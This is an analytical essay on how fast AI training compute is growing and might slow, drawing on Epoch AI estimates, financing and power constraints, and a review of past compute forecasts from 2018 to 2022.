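Spending can grow faster or slower than the compute it buys. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's power capacity tripled each year while its computing capacity quadrupled, because newer chips were more efficient. But by May 2026, the price of renting a chip for an hour had risen about 30 percent that year, according to Epoch AI. After that increase, four times the spending buys only about 3.1 times as many hours on the same chips.

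Both companies are growing faster than the world's stock of chips by taking a larger share of it, which they cannot do indefinitely. OpenAI's plans already suggest slightly slower growth. It had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 and forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, its power capacity would grow 2.5x per year instead of 3x. With chips becoming 1.4x more efficient each year, its computing capacity would grow about 3.5x per year, and the doubling time would lengthen from 6 months to about 6.6.

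## Why would compute growth level off, and at what rate?

Growth in training compute will probably slow because spending cannot keep rising 3.5x per year for long. If budgets stayed flat, compute would still double about every 1.7 years at the current rate of improvement in computing power per dollar. It would stop growing only if that improvement also stopped or if developers cut their budgets.

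### Spending and hardware

The table shows what happens to training compute if the growth rate changes for either spending (now 3.5x per year) or chip performance per dollar (now 1.49x per year).

| Spending | Performance per dollar | Training compute | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5x | 1.49x | 5.2x | 5 months |
| 3.5x | 1x | 3.5x | 6.6 months |
| 1.7x | 1.49x | 2.5x | 9 months |
| 1x | 1.49x | 1.49x | 1.7 years |
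| 1x | 1x | 1x | none |
| 0.67x | 1.49x | 1x | none |

In the last row, compute levels off even though chips are still improving, which would require budgets to shrink by a third every year.

Epoch AI gives the 1.49x in the table a 90 percent interval of 1.36x to 1.66x, so the doubling time on a flat budget could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.3 years. Performance per dollar improves in spurts, when buyers switch to a new generation of chips. It rose only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the H100. An analyst who extrapolated the 6 percent rate in mid-2024 would have expected compute on a flat budget to take 12 years to double.

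Performance per dollar depends on prices as well as engineering. Nvidia charges high margins, and by Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e provides about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average chip sold in late 2025. This comparison overstates Google's advantage, because Epoch AI counts only what Google pays to have its chips made. Still, if weak demand forced Nvidia to cut its prices, a flat budget would buy more compute, but this would be a one-time gain.

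### How long a training run can last

Part of the rise in spending comes from longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4x per year since 2020, and it expects this growth to end when runs last around nine months. A developer that starts early gets more computing time but has to use older chips and algorithms.

A simple model gives the best compromise. Suppose a developer wants to finish by a fixed date and cannot change its chips or algorithms once training starts. If the two together improve at a continuous rate h, starting L years before the deadline gives a result proportional to

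L · e^(−hL)

This is largest when L = 1/h. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3x per year and hardware 1.35x, so h is about 1.4 per year and the best length is 8.6 months (6.1 to 14.2). Training runs would reach that length around May 2027 (August 2025 to September 2029). The best length depends on this progress continuing. If hardware stopped improving, it would rise to about 11 months, which would make the slowdown slightly milder.

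Without longer runs, growth of 5x per year becomes about 3.6x, and the doubling time lengthens from 5.2 to 6.5 months.

Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute to longer runs. But if training time grows 1.4x per year and total compute grows 5x, longer runs account for only about a fifth of the growth, measured by the ratio of the logarithms. The figure of a third comes from an Epoch AI analysis that split growth since 2018, for models of all kinds, into training time, number of chips and chip speed. Training time grew 1.53x per year in that analysis, and the logarithm of 1.53 is 33 percent of the sum of the three logarithms. About half of the discrepancy comes from using 1.53x instead of 1.4x for training time. The other half comes from using a lower total, since the three factors multiply to only about 3.6x per year instead of 5x.

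Removing a third of the growth would leave 2.9x per year, compared with 3.6x if a fifth is removed. A fifth is the better share for today's language models, because the 1.4x and 5x growth rates both apply to them. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives a more direct estimate, which lies in between. It divides compute by training time for 19 models. With run length held fixed, compute grew 3.2x per year (2.3x to 4.3x), compared with 4.8x for actual training compute.

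Developers could make up the difference with more chips. Nine months on 140,000 chips provides as much compute as 12.6 months on 100,000, and the chip-hours cost about the same. But someone has to buy the extra 40,000 chips and power all 140,000 at once. If one site is too small, developers can spread a run across several, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI for GPT-4.5.

### The leading developers' share of world compute

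OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their compute faster than the world's stock of chips grows only while they have room to increase their share of it. Epoch AI estimates that the two together had 15 to 20 percent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If they start at 20 percent and grow 4x per year while the world total grows 3x, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 percent within five.

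A developer runs out of room to grow sooner if its rivals grow as quickly. Epoch AI's estimates for the five leading developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That was 38 to 51 percent of the compute in operation, depending on how long new chips take to install.

Once these shares stop rising, the developers' compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Sustaining 4x growth per year would then require capital spending on AI to grow about 2.7x per year, even with chips improving 1.49x per year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of current world output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. If capital spending instead grows about 70 percent a year, as it has recently at the largest cloud companies, new compute will grow about 2.5x per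 year and double every nine months.

The compute used in the largest training runs could grow faster than a developer's total compute for a while, because each run uses only part of that total. OpenAI devotes half its compute to research and development. If final training runs take a quarter of that half, they use an eighth of the total. If training compute grew 5x per year while total compute grew 2.5x, that share would double every year and reach 100 percent in three years. Developers would have to stop increasing the share well before then, since they also need compute for experiments and users.

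### Cash flow and borrowing

Capital spending at the largest cloud companies is overtaking the cash their businesses bring in. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to spend more than $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times what they spent in 2024 (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*). Epoch AI calculated in June that capital spending by these four and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

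Analysts expect the five companies' capital spending to exceed their operating cash flow in each fiscal year from 2026 to 2028, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence research reported in *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！* (2026) by the Chinese financial outlet 金融界. After the latest quarterly results, analysts raised their spending forecasts for those years by $189 billion but their cash-flow forecasts by only $102 billion.

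The same research projects that the five companies will spend $5.8 trillion from 2026 to 2030. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects about $770 billion for 2026. From there, spending would have to grow only about 1.2x per year to total $5.8 trillion. New compute would then grow about 1.8x per year and double every 14 months. But analysts may well raise the total again, since it was $5.3 trillion as recently as August.

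Companies can spend more than they earn if investors lend them the difference. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic did this. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Outside investors then committed nearly all of that amount as debt:

- About $34.5 billion pays for Google's TPU chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, covers part of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying.
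- About $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites. Anthropic leases space in them through a company called Fluidstack, and Google provides support if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

Investors charge 5.75 percent on most of the TPU debt that Broadcom supports and 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't support. Broadcom's promise explains only part of the gap, because the supported lenders also get their money back first. Some investors were still willing to take the risk without Broadcom's support. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth.

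That conclusion is convincing for 2026 but less so for later years. The suppliers' promises put their own finances at risk, and Broadcom has capped its exposure on this deal at a reported $29 billion. Lenders are also counting on revenue to keep rising, as it has so far. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August. If that revenue grew 3x per year, it would match the size of the current world economy in about six years. You and Bye use this extrapolation to show that revenue growth must slow within that time unless AI reshapes the whole economy. They do not consider it a reasonable forecast.

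### Power, chips and data

However much developers spend, they cannot buy more electricity or chips than suppliers can provide. In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each physical constraint would allow by 2030. The last column shows the yearly growth each estimate would allow between July 2025, starting from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP, and mid-2030.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | Growth allowed per year |
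|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site (1 to 5 GW) | 1e28 to 3e29 | 1.8x to 3.6x |
| Power across several US sites (2 to 45 GW) | 2e28 to 2e30 | 2.1x to 5.3x |
| Chip production | 1e29 to 5e30 | 2.9x to 6.3x |
| Training data | 6e28 to 2e32 | 2.6x to 13x |
| Latency | 3e30 to 1e32 | 5.7x to 11x |

Latency is the minimum time each training step takes. A larger model needs more steps, and developers can do only some of them in parallel, so adding chips eventually stops speeding up training.

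Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power as the first limiting constraint. Training compute would have to grow 3.3x per year from Grok 4's level to reach that size by mid-2030. At 5x per year, it would get there in early 2029.

Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that took 4e25 FLOP and 27 megawatts to train. A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, simpler arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed 24-fold, to about 6 GW. If runs stayed at Llama's 72 days, the same training would need about 17 GW, so a limit on run length would also increase the power needed.

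Epoch AI expected US data centres to have about 30 GW of power for AI in 2030, of which the largest developer could use about 8 GW for one training run. This now looks low. OpenAI forecasts that it alone will have at least 10 GW of capacity in 2027, although it will use much of that to serve customers. Epoch AI also finds that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centres in about two years, well within the time left before 2030.

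For chips, the 2024 study projected that about 100 million H100-equivalents would be available for training in 2030, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. If additions to the world's stock keep growing 2.5x per year, the stock will pass 100 million in 2027. According to Epoch AI, the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors into one unit. Manufacturers had enough capacity to make the processors. Once that capacity is also used up, they will need new factories, which take much longer to build.

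### Longer lead times

Writing for Epoch AI in September 2025, Edelman and Ho argued that such delays would slow compute growth well before it reached a hard limit. In their account, investors will expand about tenfold at a time and check the results before expanding again, because committing to a thousandfold expansion all at once would be too expensive if they had overestimated the returns. Each step takes longer than the last because larger projects have longer lead times.

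| What the developer needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

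Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to lead times. Edelman and Ho estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2x per year. On that trend, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. Longer lead times would delay it by five years, to around 2035. Delays at each step accumulate, so the total is five years even though going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases.

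If spending rises from $15 billion to $1 trillion over ten years, it grows about 1.5x per year. With performance per dollar still improving 1.49x per year, physical computing capacity would grow about 2.3x per year and double every ten months. These rates are averages, and growth would be slower towards the end. The argument also applies to a developer's total compute, and Edelman and Ho thought training runs could keep growing 5x per year for another one to two years if developers gave them a larger share of it.

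Edelman and Ho had several doubts about their own argument. Investors might learn to judge returns before a product comes out, for example from better benchmarks. Governments might pay for a crash programme, and AI might speed up construction. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a project of that size typically takes about two years. They also allowed that the effect might be half as large, with lead times growing by four months per tenfold increase instead of eight. Elsewhere they used a year instead of eight months, so the size of the effect was uncertain even in their own account.

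Events since then have mostly gone against the argument. By Epoch AI's figures, compute spending is growing 3x per year at OpenAI and 4x at Anthropic, both well above 2.2x. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion to open in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it by January 2028. Investors have also been less cautious than the argument assumes, since Anthropic arranged much of its financing before its revenue surged in 2026.

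The longest lead times have not yet been tested, however. Edelman and Ho expect developers to need new chip factories when compute spending reaches $300 billion. If OpenAI's compute spending kept tripling every year from the $50 billion planned for 2026, it would reach that level in about 2028. Any new factories ready by then would already have to be under construction.

### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

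Nesov examined what happens once budgets stop growing altogether. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on LessWrong, tracks the systems that developers use for the largest training runs:

| Year | Training system | Speed (FLOP/s) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips, used for GPT-4 | 7.2e18 | |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 1e20 | $4 billion to $5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in Abilene, Texas | 1.1e21 | $22 billion to $28 billion |
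| 2028 | Projection | 1.5e22 | $140 billion |

The speed of these systems grew about 3.55x per year from 2022 to 2026. This figure excludes changes in run length, which is why it is so close to the 3.6x calculated above. Nesov considered $140 billion for a 2028 system "borderline plausible". The same trend leads to $770 billion in 2030, which he thought companies could not afford unless AI had become a transformative commercial success.

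If spending on each system levels off, growth falls to the rate at which performance per dollar improves, which Nesov put at 1.4x per year. From 2022 to 2028, speed would have risen about 2,000-fold. Repeating that at 1.4x takes

ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years

so training systems would not reach the next 2,000-fold increase until about 2050. The doubling time would go from 6.6 months to about two years. The result is sensitive to the hardware trend. Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.49x shortens the wait to 19 years, and its interval of 1.36x to 1.66x gives anything from 15 to 25 years.

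A commenter on the post thought 1.4x was too low and broke growth down by chip supply instead of spending. Training compute then depends on how many chips the world makes, how much each square millimetre of chip can compute, and what share of all chips goes into one training run. The share cannot rise forever, but the commenter expected production to keep growing 1.3x per year and chips to improve 1.2x per year, which together give about 1.56x. At that rate, 2,000-fold growth takes 17 years. The commenter suggested that Nesov had overlooked falling profit margins, since chip designers would have to lower their prices when demand grew more slowly.

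Nesov answered that lower margins would help only once. Removing them could cut the cost of a training system by about 60 percent at most, which would take 2.8 years off the 22.5. He also doubted that the world's chip supply mattered much for a single company's training system, since that depends on what the company can afford.

Nesov did accept that budgets would probably keep rising slowly. The largest investment projects of the dot-com boom cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the largest technology companies could spend about $80 billion a year. By analogy, he guessed that a leading company in 2050 might spend three times as much per year as the $140 billion he had projected for the largest systems of the late 2020s. If it put two years' budget into one system, the system would cost $840 billion. Spending at that level would move the end of the second 2,000-fold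 increase from 2050 to about 2045 and imply growth of about 1.55x per year, close to the commenter's figure. He predicted uneven growth, with a crash in the early 2030s followed by faster growth from a lower base.

The date when funding stops rising is less certain than the growth rate afterwards. In the comments, Nesov suggested that if AI did not get much better, the leading companies might earn on the order of $100 billion a year, as today's technology giants do. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that by August 2026 and were still growing fast, so funding is less likely to stop rising by 2029 than it seemed in 2025. However, the hardware for his 2028 projection may arrive late. The projection requires 1.5e22 FLOP/s, or about 15 million H100s at the speed he assumes per chip, which is four times Hyperion's projected capacity in January 2028. Nesov thought that sites large enough for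 such a system might not open until 2029 to 2031.

Another commenter questioned whether hardware would keep improving. Chip makers pay for research out of sales, so if spending on chips stopped growing, their research budgets probably would too. If past gains depended on ever larger budgets, progress could then fall to almost nothing. Nesov agreed that this would make the slowdown worse, but he noted that performance per dollar has kept improving for decades despite repeated doubts about what would sustain it. He also thought the research already under way might take years to reach the market. If performance per dollar improved only 1.1x per year, compute on a flat budget would take more than seven years to double and about 80 years to grow 2,000-fold.

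## How did earlier forecasts of compute growth turn out?

Some forecasts from 2018 to 2022 were far too high and others were too low. Extending OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months to July 2025 gives a training run about 55,000 times larger than Grok 4, the largest known run (about 5e26 FLOP). Several forecasters saw that this trend could not last, but some of them expected far too little growth. Starting from GPT-3 and doubling every six months gives a figure within about 20 percent of Grok 4's training compute.

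### Extending a constant doubling time

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, gives AlphaGo Zero's training compute as 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6e23 FLOP. DeepMind published the system in October 2017, 93 months before Grok 4. At one doubling every 3.4 months, that leads to

1.6e23 × 2^(93/3.4) ≈ 2.8e31 FLOP

At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, such a run would cost about $27 trillion, roughly a quarter of the world's annual output. The table shows how the result depends on the starting model and the doubling time.

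| Starting model | Doubling time | Forecast for July 2025 (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | 3.4 months | 2.8e31 | 55,000x too high |
| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | 6 months | 7.4e27 | 15x too high |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 3.4 months | 9.6e28 | 190x too high |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 6 months | 4.0e26 | 20% too low |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 9.9 months | 2.4e25 | 21x too low |

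Most of the difference comes from the doubling time. In a forecast that starts from AlphaGo Zero, lengthening it from 3.4 to 6 months lowers the result about 3,700-fold. The choice of starting model changes the forecast by a factor of 19, because GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero after 31 months, enough time for five doublings at six months each.

The starting value is disputed. If the forecast starts from Epoch AI's lower estimate of AlphaGo Zero's training compute, which probably leaves out self-play, a six-month doubling time gives a result 17 times too low instead of 15 times too high.

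The six-month forecast was also partly lucky. Sevilla and colleagues measured that rate across milestone models of all sizes. For the largest models, which include GPT-3 by size, their main estimate was 9.9 months, used in the last row of the table. Even the fast end of their interval, 7.7 months, would have given a forecast six times too low. They warned that the slower growth among large models might be noise, and the frontier later grew at about the faster rate. The six-month forecast also holds up when it starts from a model other than GPT-3. Google's PaLM, from April 2022, took about 2.5e24 FLOP, and doubling that every six months gives a little under half of Grok 4's compute.

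OpenAI thought 3.4-month doublings could continue for "several more years" if developers had enough economic incentive, but it did not forecast them through 2025. Carey quotes Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's co-founders, making a bolder prediction to a committee of the US House of Representatives in 2018, "We expect this to continue for the next 5 years". If the trend had continued from AlphaGo Zero, a training run would have used about 1.7e29 FLOP by mid-2023. GPT-4, the largest known model by then, used about 8,000 times less.

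OpenAI also wrote that "absolute limits remain far away", because the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware and the largest training runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars. But if hardware costs had grown as fast as compute, at 11.5x per year, $5 million would have become $1 trillion in five years.

### Carey's limit on spending

Carey calculated how long anyone could afford to continue OpenAI's trend. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. Compute was growing tenfold about every year, while the price of computation was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so he concluded that the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

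He then set two limits on spending. A technology company might spend $20 billion on one experiment, about as much as Amazon or Google then spent on research and development in a year. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1 percent of GDP, the same share it spent at the peak of the Manhattan Project. Companies would reach their limit in about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in 5 to 6. Specialised chips that made computation 1,000 times cheaper would add three to four years, so the trend could last ten years at most.

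Carey calculated that compute took 0.97 years to grow tenfold, but mistakenly used 0.97 as the number of orders of magnitude gained per year, which should be 1.03. The error hardly matters because both numbers are close to one. The corrected times are 3.5 to 4.2 years for companies and 4.5 to 5.5 years for the government.

He was right that the trend would not outlast his limits, but developers never came near his spending ceilings in that time. Grok 4 cost about $490 million, according to Epoch AI, a fortieth of what he thought a company could afford. His assumption about prices also held up. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero's final training run cost about $3 million, which implies that compute per dollar rose about 19-fold by the time of Grok 4, or tenfold every six years. However, the growth rate he took from OpenAI stopped holding years before money would have run out.

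Carey's ceiling on spending by a company, based on 2018 budgets, would now be too low. OpenAI plans to spend two and a half times that amount on compute in 2026, although the money will pay for much more than one training run.

### Lyzhov's stall

In *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), Lyzhov argued that OpenAI's trend had ended around the time OpenAI published it. The compute used in the largest training run had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. Returning to the trend would have required a run about 100 times larger than GPT-3's, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

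Lyzhov was right that developers had fallen far behind the 3.4-month trend, but the "severe slowdown" was a misleading guide to what came next. A year later, PaLM used eight times as much compute as GPT-3, and in March 2023 GPT-4 used nearly 70 times as much. Grok 4 used 1,600 times as much as GPT-3, yet its cost falls within the range Lyzhov gave for a run only 100 times larger.

How much growth stalled also depends on how analysts classify AlphaGo Zero's practice games. With Epoch AI's lower figure, compute doubled every 5.8 months between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, then every 3.5 months between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, so growth sped up instead of slowing. That comparison exaggerates the later growth, because on this count AlphaGo Zero was not the largest model of its time. Still, the three-year stall was weak evidence about the future, because it disappears when analysts classify those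 games differently.

### Lohn and Musser's cost projection

Lohn and Musser (2022) made another argument from cost in a paper also called *AI and Compute*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. They extended the 3.4-month trend and multiplied the compute by the price of renting Google's chips, about $450 per petaflop/s-day.

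On that trend, the largest model would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion laser laboratory, by October 2022. It would cost more than the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson by May 2023, more than a year of the Apollo program (scaled to today's economy) by October 2024, and more than the GDP of the United States by June 2026.

Falling compute prices barely delayed the crossing. It moved to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years. The delay was small because when training compute doubles every 3.4 months, a price that halves every two years offsets only about one doubling in seven.

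Chip supply set a similar limit. By December 2025, training a single model that kept up with the trend would take every GPU in every data centre three years. Ten times as many chips would delay this by only a year.

Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and perhaps already had. GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the training compute that their trend line implied for its release date. AlphaGo Zero, an unusually large run for its time, was well above the line. Extending the line itself to July 2025 gives about 5e29 FLOP, which is 1,000 times too high instead of 55,000 times.

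They were right that the trend would end but underestimated the growth that would follow. They expected future progress to depend much more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on massive increases in compute. They suggested that GPT-4 had been slow to arrive because OpenAI had turned to adapting GPT-3 for commercial products. GPT-4 came out 14 months after their paper. Training it took 2.1e25 FLOP, about half of what they had estimated for a model with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3. Grok 4 took about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4.

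The date in their argument depends heavily on the growth rate. GPT-3 probably cost about $4.6 million, according to an estimate they cite. If that cost had doubled every six months from May 2020, it would pass US GDP around 2031 instead of 2026. Growth at that pace also can't continue forever, but it allows a much larger increase before it has to stop.

### Cotra's spending path

In her 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers could afford enough compute to train AI with effects as large as the Industrial Revolution's. According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, she expected spending to grow rapidly until 2025 and more slowly after that.

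Her path for the most expensive training run had three stages:

- Spending would reach $1 billion in 2025, which meant doubling about every six months.
- It would then double about every two years, reaching around $100 billion by 2040.
- Eventually it would level off at 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy and grow with it, at about 3 percent a year, which is a doubling every 23 years.

Grok 4 cost about half of the $1 billion that Cotra had forecast for 2025. She had also assumed that a dollar would buy 4e17 FLOP, whereas the estimates for Grok 4 imply about 1e18. The two errors nearly cancel, so her forecast implied 4e26 FLOP, only 20 percent less than Grok 4 used.

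Correcting one of two offsetting errors can make a forecast worse. In 2022 Cotra raised her estimate of compute per dollar to 3.8e18 FLOP, because newer chips were better, large buyers paid less and developers were using their chips more efficiently. At that rate, $1 billion would buy nearly eight times as much compute as Grok 4 used. She also thought a billion-dollar training run by 2025 had become slightly less likely after technology stocks fell.

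*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, also finds that Cotra was close on spending and compute per dollar but left out the growing length of training runs. Her largest error was on algorithms, which she expected to improve about 30 percent a year. The actual rate was closer to 200 percent.

The slower stage of Cotra's forecast has only just begun. In that stage, spending on individual training runs would double every two years and compute per dollar every two and a half, so training compute would double about every 13 months. So far, total compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic is growing much faster than the 1.4x per year she expected for individual runs, though those totals cover much more than training runs.

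### The superforecasters

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked similar questions in a tournament for experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares their answers with Cotra's. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. That was already too low in 2023, according to Epoch AI's estimates at the time.

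Their long-run forecast was even lower. The median answers for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending on the most expensive run would double only every 8.4 years, reaching about $300 million in 2050. Grok 4 passed that figure in 2025.

Some of their reasons came from the earlier slowdown arguments. One team cited Carey's post as evidence that the trend could last only a few more years. It also pointed out that a model on OpenAI's trend would have cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion in 2021 (Lyzhov's range), while GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. Others thought training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years, or expected technology companies to cut back. Many started from current costs and multiplied them by a modest factor.

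### A model that reverts to slower growth

Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla made the most explicit forecast of a slowdown in a 2022 projection published by Epoch AI. They assumed that compute would keep doubling about every six months for a while, then gradually return to the 20-month doubling time typical of the decades before 2010. The date of this "reversion" was uncertain, so they repeated Carey's calculation with a six-month doubling time and described three scenarios.

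| Scenario | Weight | Time for computation to become 10x cheaper | Fast growth lasts until about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 0.75 | 12 years | 2030 |
| Middle of the road | 0.20 | 7 years | 2034 |
| Bullish | 0.05 | 4 years | 2040 |

The later dates also assume that specialised chips extend fast growth by about three years in the middle scenario and six in the bullish one. Each of the three scenarios was a spread of possible dates, and Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla combined the spreads using weights they chose by judgement.

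For a given reversion date R, the growth rate at time t is a weighted geometric mean of the fast and slow rates:

g(t) = g_fast^w(t) × g_slow^(1 − w(t))

w(t) = exp(−(t − 2022)² / (2 × (R − 2022)²))

The weight w starts at 1 in 2022, when growth is fully at the fast rate, and falls towards 0. For the slow rate, they took the geometric mean of their own pre-2010 estimate and the rate implied by a 20-month doubling time, because they had too little data on early models for a precise estimate. They then simulated 10,000 paths, each with its own reversion date and with growth rates estimated from a random resample of the data.

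The same weights apply to doubling times. If the fast and slow ones are exactly 6 and 20 months, the doubling time at time t is 6^w × 20^(1 − w) months:

| Reversion date | Mid-2025 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 6.7 months | 9.6 months | 18.2 months |
| 2034 | 6.3 months | 7.6 months | 13.5 months |
| 2040 | 6.1 months | 6.7 months | 9.6 months |

The published formula does not quite match its description. Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla say that w is one half at the reversion date, but setting t equal to R gives e^(−1/2), or about 0.61. The doubling time on that date is therefore 9.6 months instead of the 11 months that equal weights would give. If the reversion date is 2030, w falls to one half in about mid-2031.

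A larger problem is that the published equations calculate compute by applying the latest growth rate to every year since 2022, instead of applying each year's own rate. Under these equations, compute in the 2030 scenario would grow only about fourfold during the 2030s. The published median grows more than 5,000-fold over that decade, so the simulation evidently didn't use the equations as published.

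The model's median forecast for 2025 was 10^25.9 FLOP (about 8e25), with a range from 10^25.33 to 10^26.14. Grok 4 used 10^26.7 FLOP, six times the median and nearly four times the top of the range. If the forecast was for the start of 2025, another six months of growth would roughly double the forecast figures, but Grok 4 would still be above the range.

The assumed slowdown accounts for little of this miss, because even with a reversion date of 2030 it lowers compute in mid-2025 by only about 15 percent. The starting level matters more. Halving the 2025 median six times gives about 1.2e24 FLOP for early 2022, and PaLM used twice that a few months later. The published formula uses a single starting value for 2022, so the range reflects uncertainty about growth but not about the starting level. Compute also grew slightly faster than the model assumed, doubling about every five months between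 PaLM and Grok 4.

Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla called their figures "projections, not predictions", and worried mainly that hardware progress would slow and make the figures too high. But in July 2025, Grok 4 reached the bottom of their range for 2030. Their projected return to slower growth remains untested, since even their bearish scenario has fast growth lasting until about 2030.

### Why a correct argument led to bad forecasts

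Carey, Lyzhov, and Lohn and Musser all showed that compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months, or had already stopped doing so. That conclusion is compatible with both a plateau and the 5x per year growth that developers went on to achieve. Cost arguments set an upper limit on growth but give no reason to expect growth far below it. The superforecasters who cited these arguments went beyond them by assuming that spending would hardly grow at all.

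People who trusted the 3.4-month trend made the opposite mistake. They extended a rate that was probably, in part, a one-off.

The forecasts that were too high look much worse than those that were too low, partly because errors in the growth rate compound. If compute doubles every six months, a forecast that assumes a doubling time of 3.4 months overshoots by another factor of two about every eight months, while one that assumes ten months falls behind by another factor of two every 15 months. The first is wrong by 0.46 orders of magnitude per year and the second by 0.24, so their growth rate errors differ much less than 55,000 times too high and 21 times too low would suggest.

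## How can compute be projected when the growth rate itself changes?

Forecasters can assume a different growth rate for each period, combine them, and report how much compute results or when it passes a threshold. If training compute keeps growing 5x per year from Grok 4's level, it passes 1e29 FLOP in late 2028. If growth falls to 1.4x per year at the start of 2028, it passes that level in late 2031. Forecasts that tie AI progress to compute also move later when compute growth slows, though recent results from OpenAI raise doubts about how closely the two are linked.

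### Adding up a changing rate

When the continuous growth rate g varies over time, compute after t years follows from adding up the rate over the whole period:

ln C(t) = ln C₀ + ∫₀ᵗ g(s) ds

To project compute from yearly figures, multiply the growth factors for each year together. Suppose training compute grows 5x in the first year after Grok 4, then 4x, 3x, 2x and 1.4x. It would rise 168-fold in five years, to about 8.4e28 FLOP in mid-2030. The same method works for a plateau, where each year without growth has a factor of 1.

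Each year needs its own growth rate. Applying the last year's 1.4x to all five years would give total growth of only 5.4x, which is the mistake in the published equations of the 2022 reversion model.

The order of the yearly growth factors affects when compute reaches a given level along the way, but not the final level. With the factors above, compute passes 1e28 FLOP in mid-2027. With the same five factors in reverse order, it would pass that level in early 2029.

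### A trend with one break

The simplest changing trend is a kinked exponential, with one growth rate before a break and another after it. Let D be the distance to the threshold in orders of magnitude, b the number of years until the break, and r₁ and r₂ the growth in OOM per year before and after it. If compute has not reached the threshold by the break, the total wait is

b + (D − r₁ · b) / r₂

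Reaching 1e29 FLOP from Grok 4's 5e26 in July 2025 requires a 200-fold increase, or 2.30 orders of magnitude (OOM). At 5x per year (0.70 OOM), this takes 3.3 years, until October 2028. If growth instead slows to 1.4x per year (0.146 OOM) in January 2028, compute will have grown by 1.75 OOM by then, to 2.8e28 FLOP. The remaining 0.55 OOM takes another 3.8 years, until October 2031.

The table shows when compute passes 1e29 FLOP for other break dates and growth rates after the break. The 1.4x column is close to growth on flat budgets, 2.5x matches the recent growth in AI chip sales, and 3.6x is the growth rate if the only change is that training runs stop getting longer.

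| Break | 1.2x after | 1.4x after | 2.5x after | 3.6x after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | October 2042 | July 2035 | February 2030 | April 2029 |
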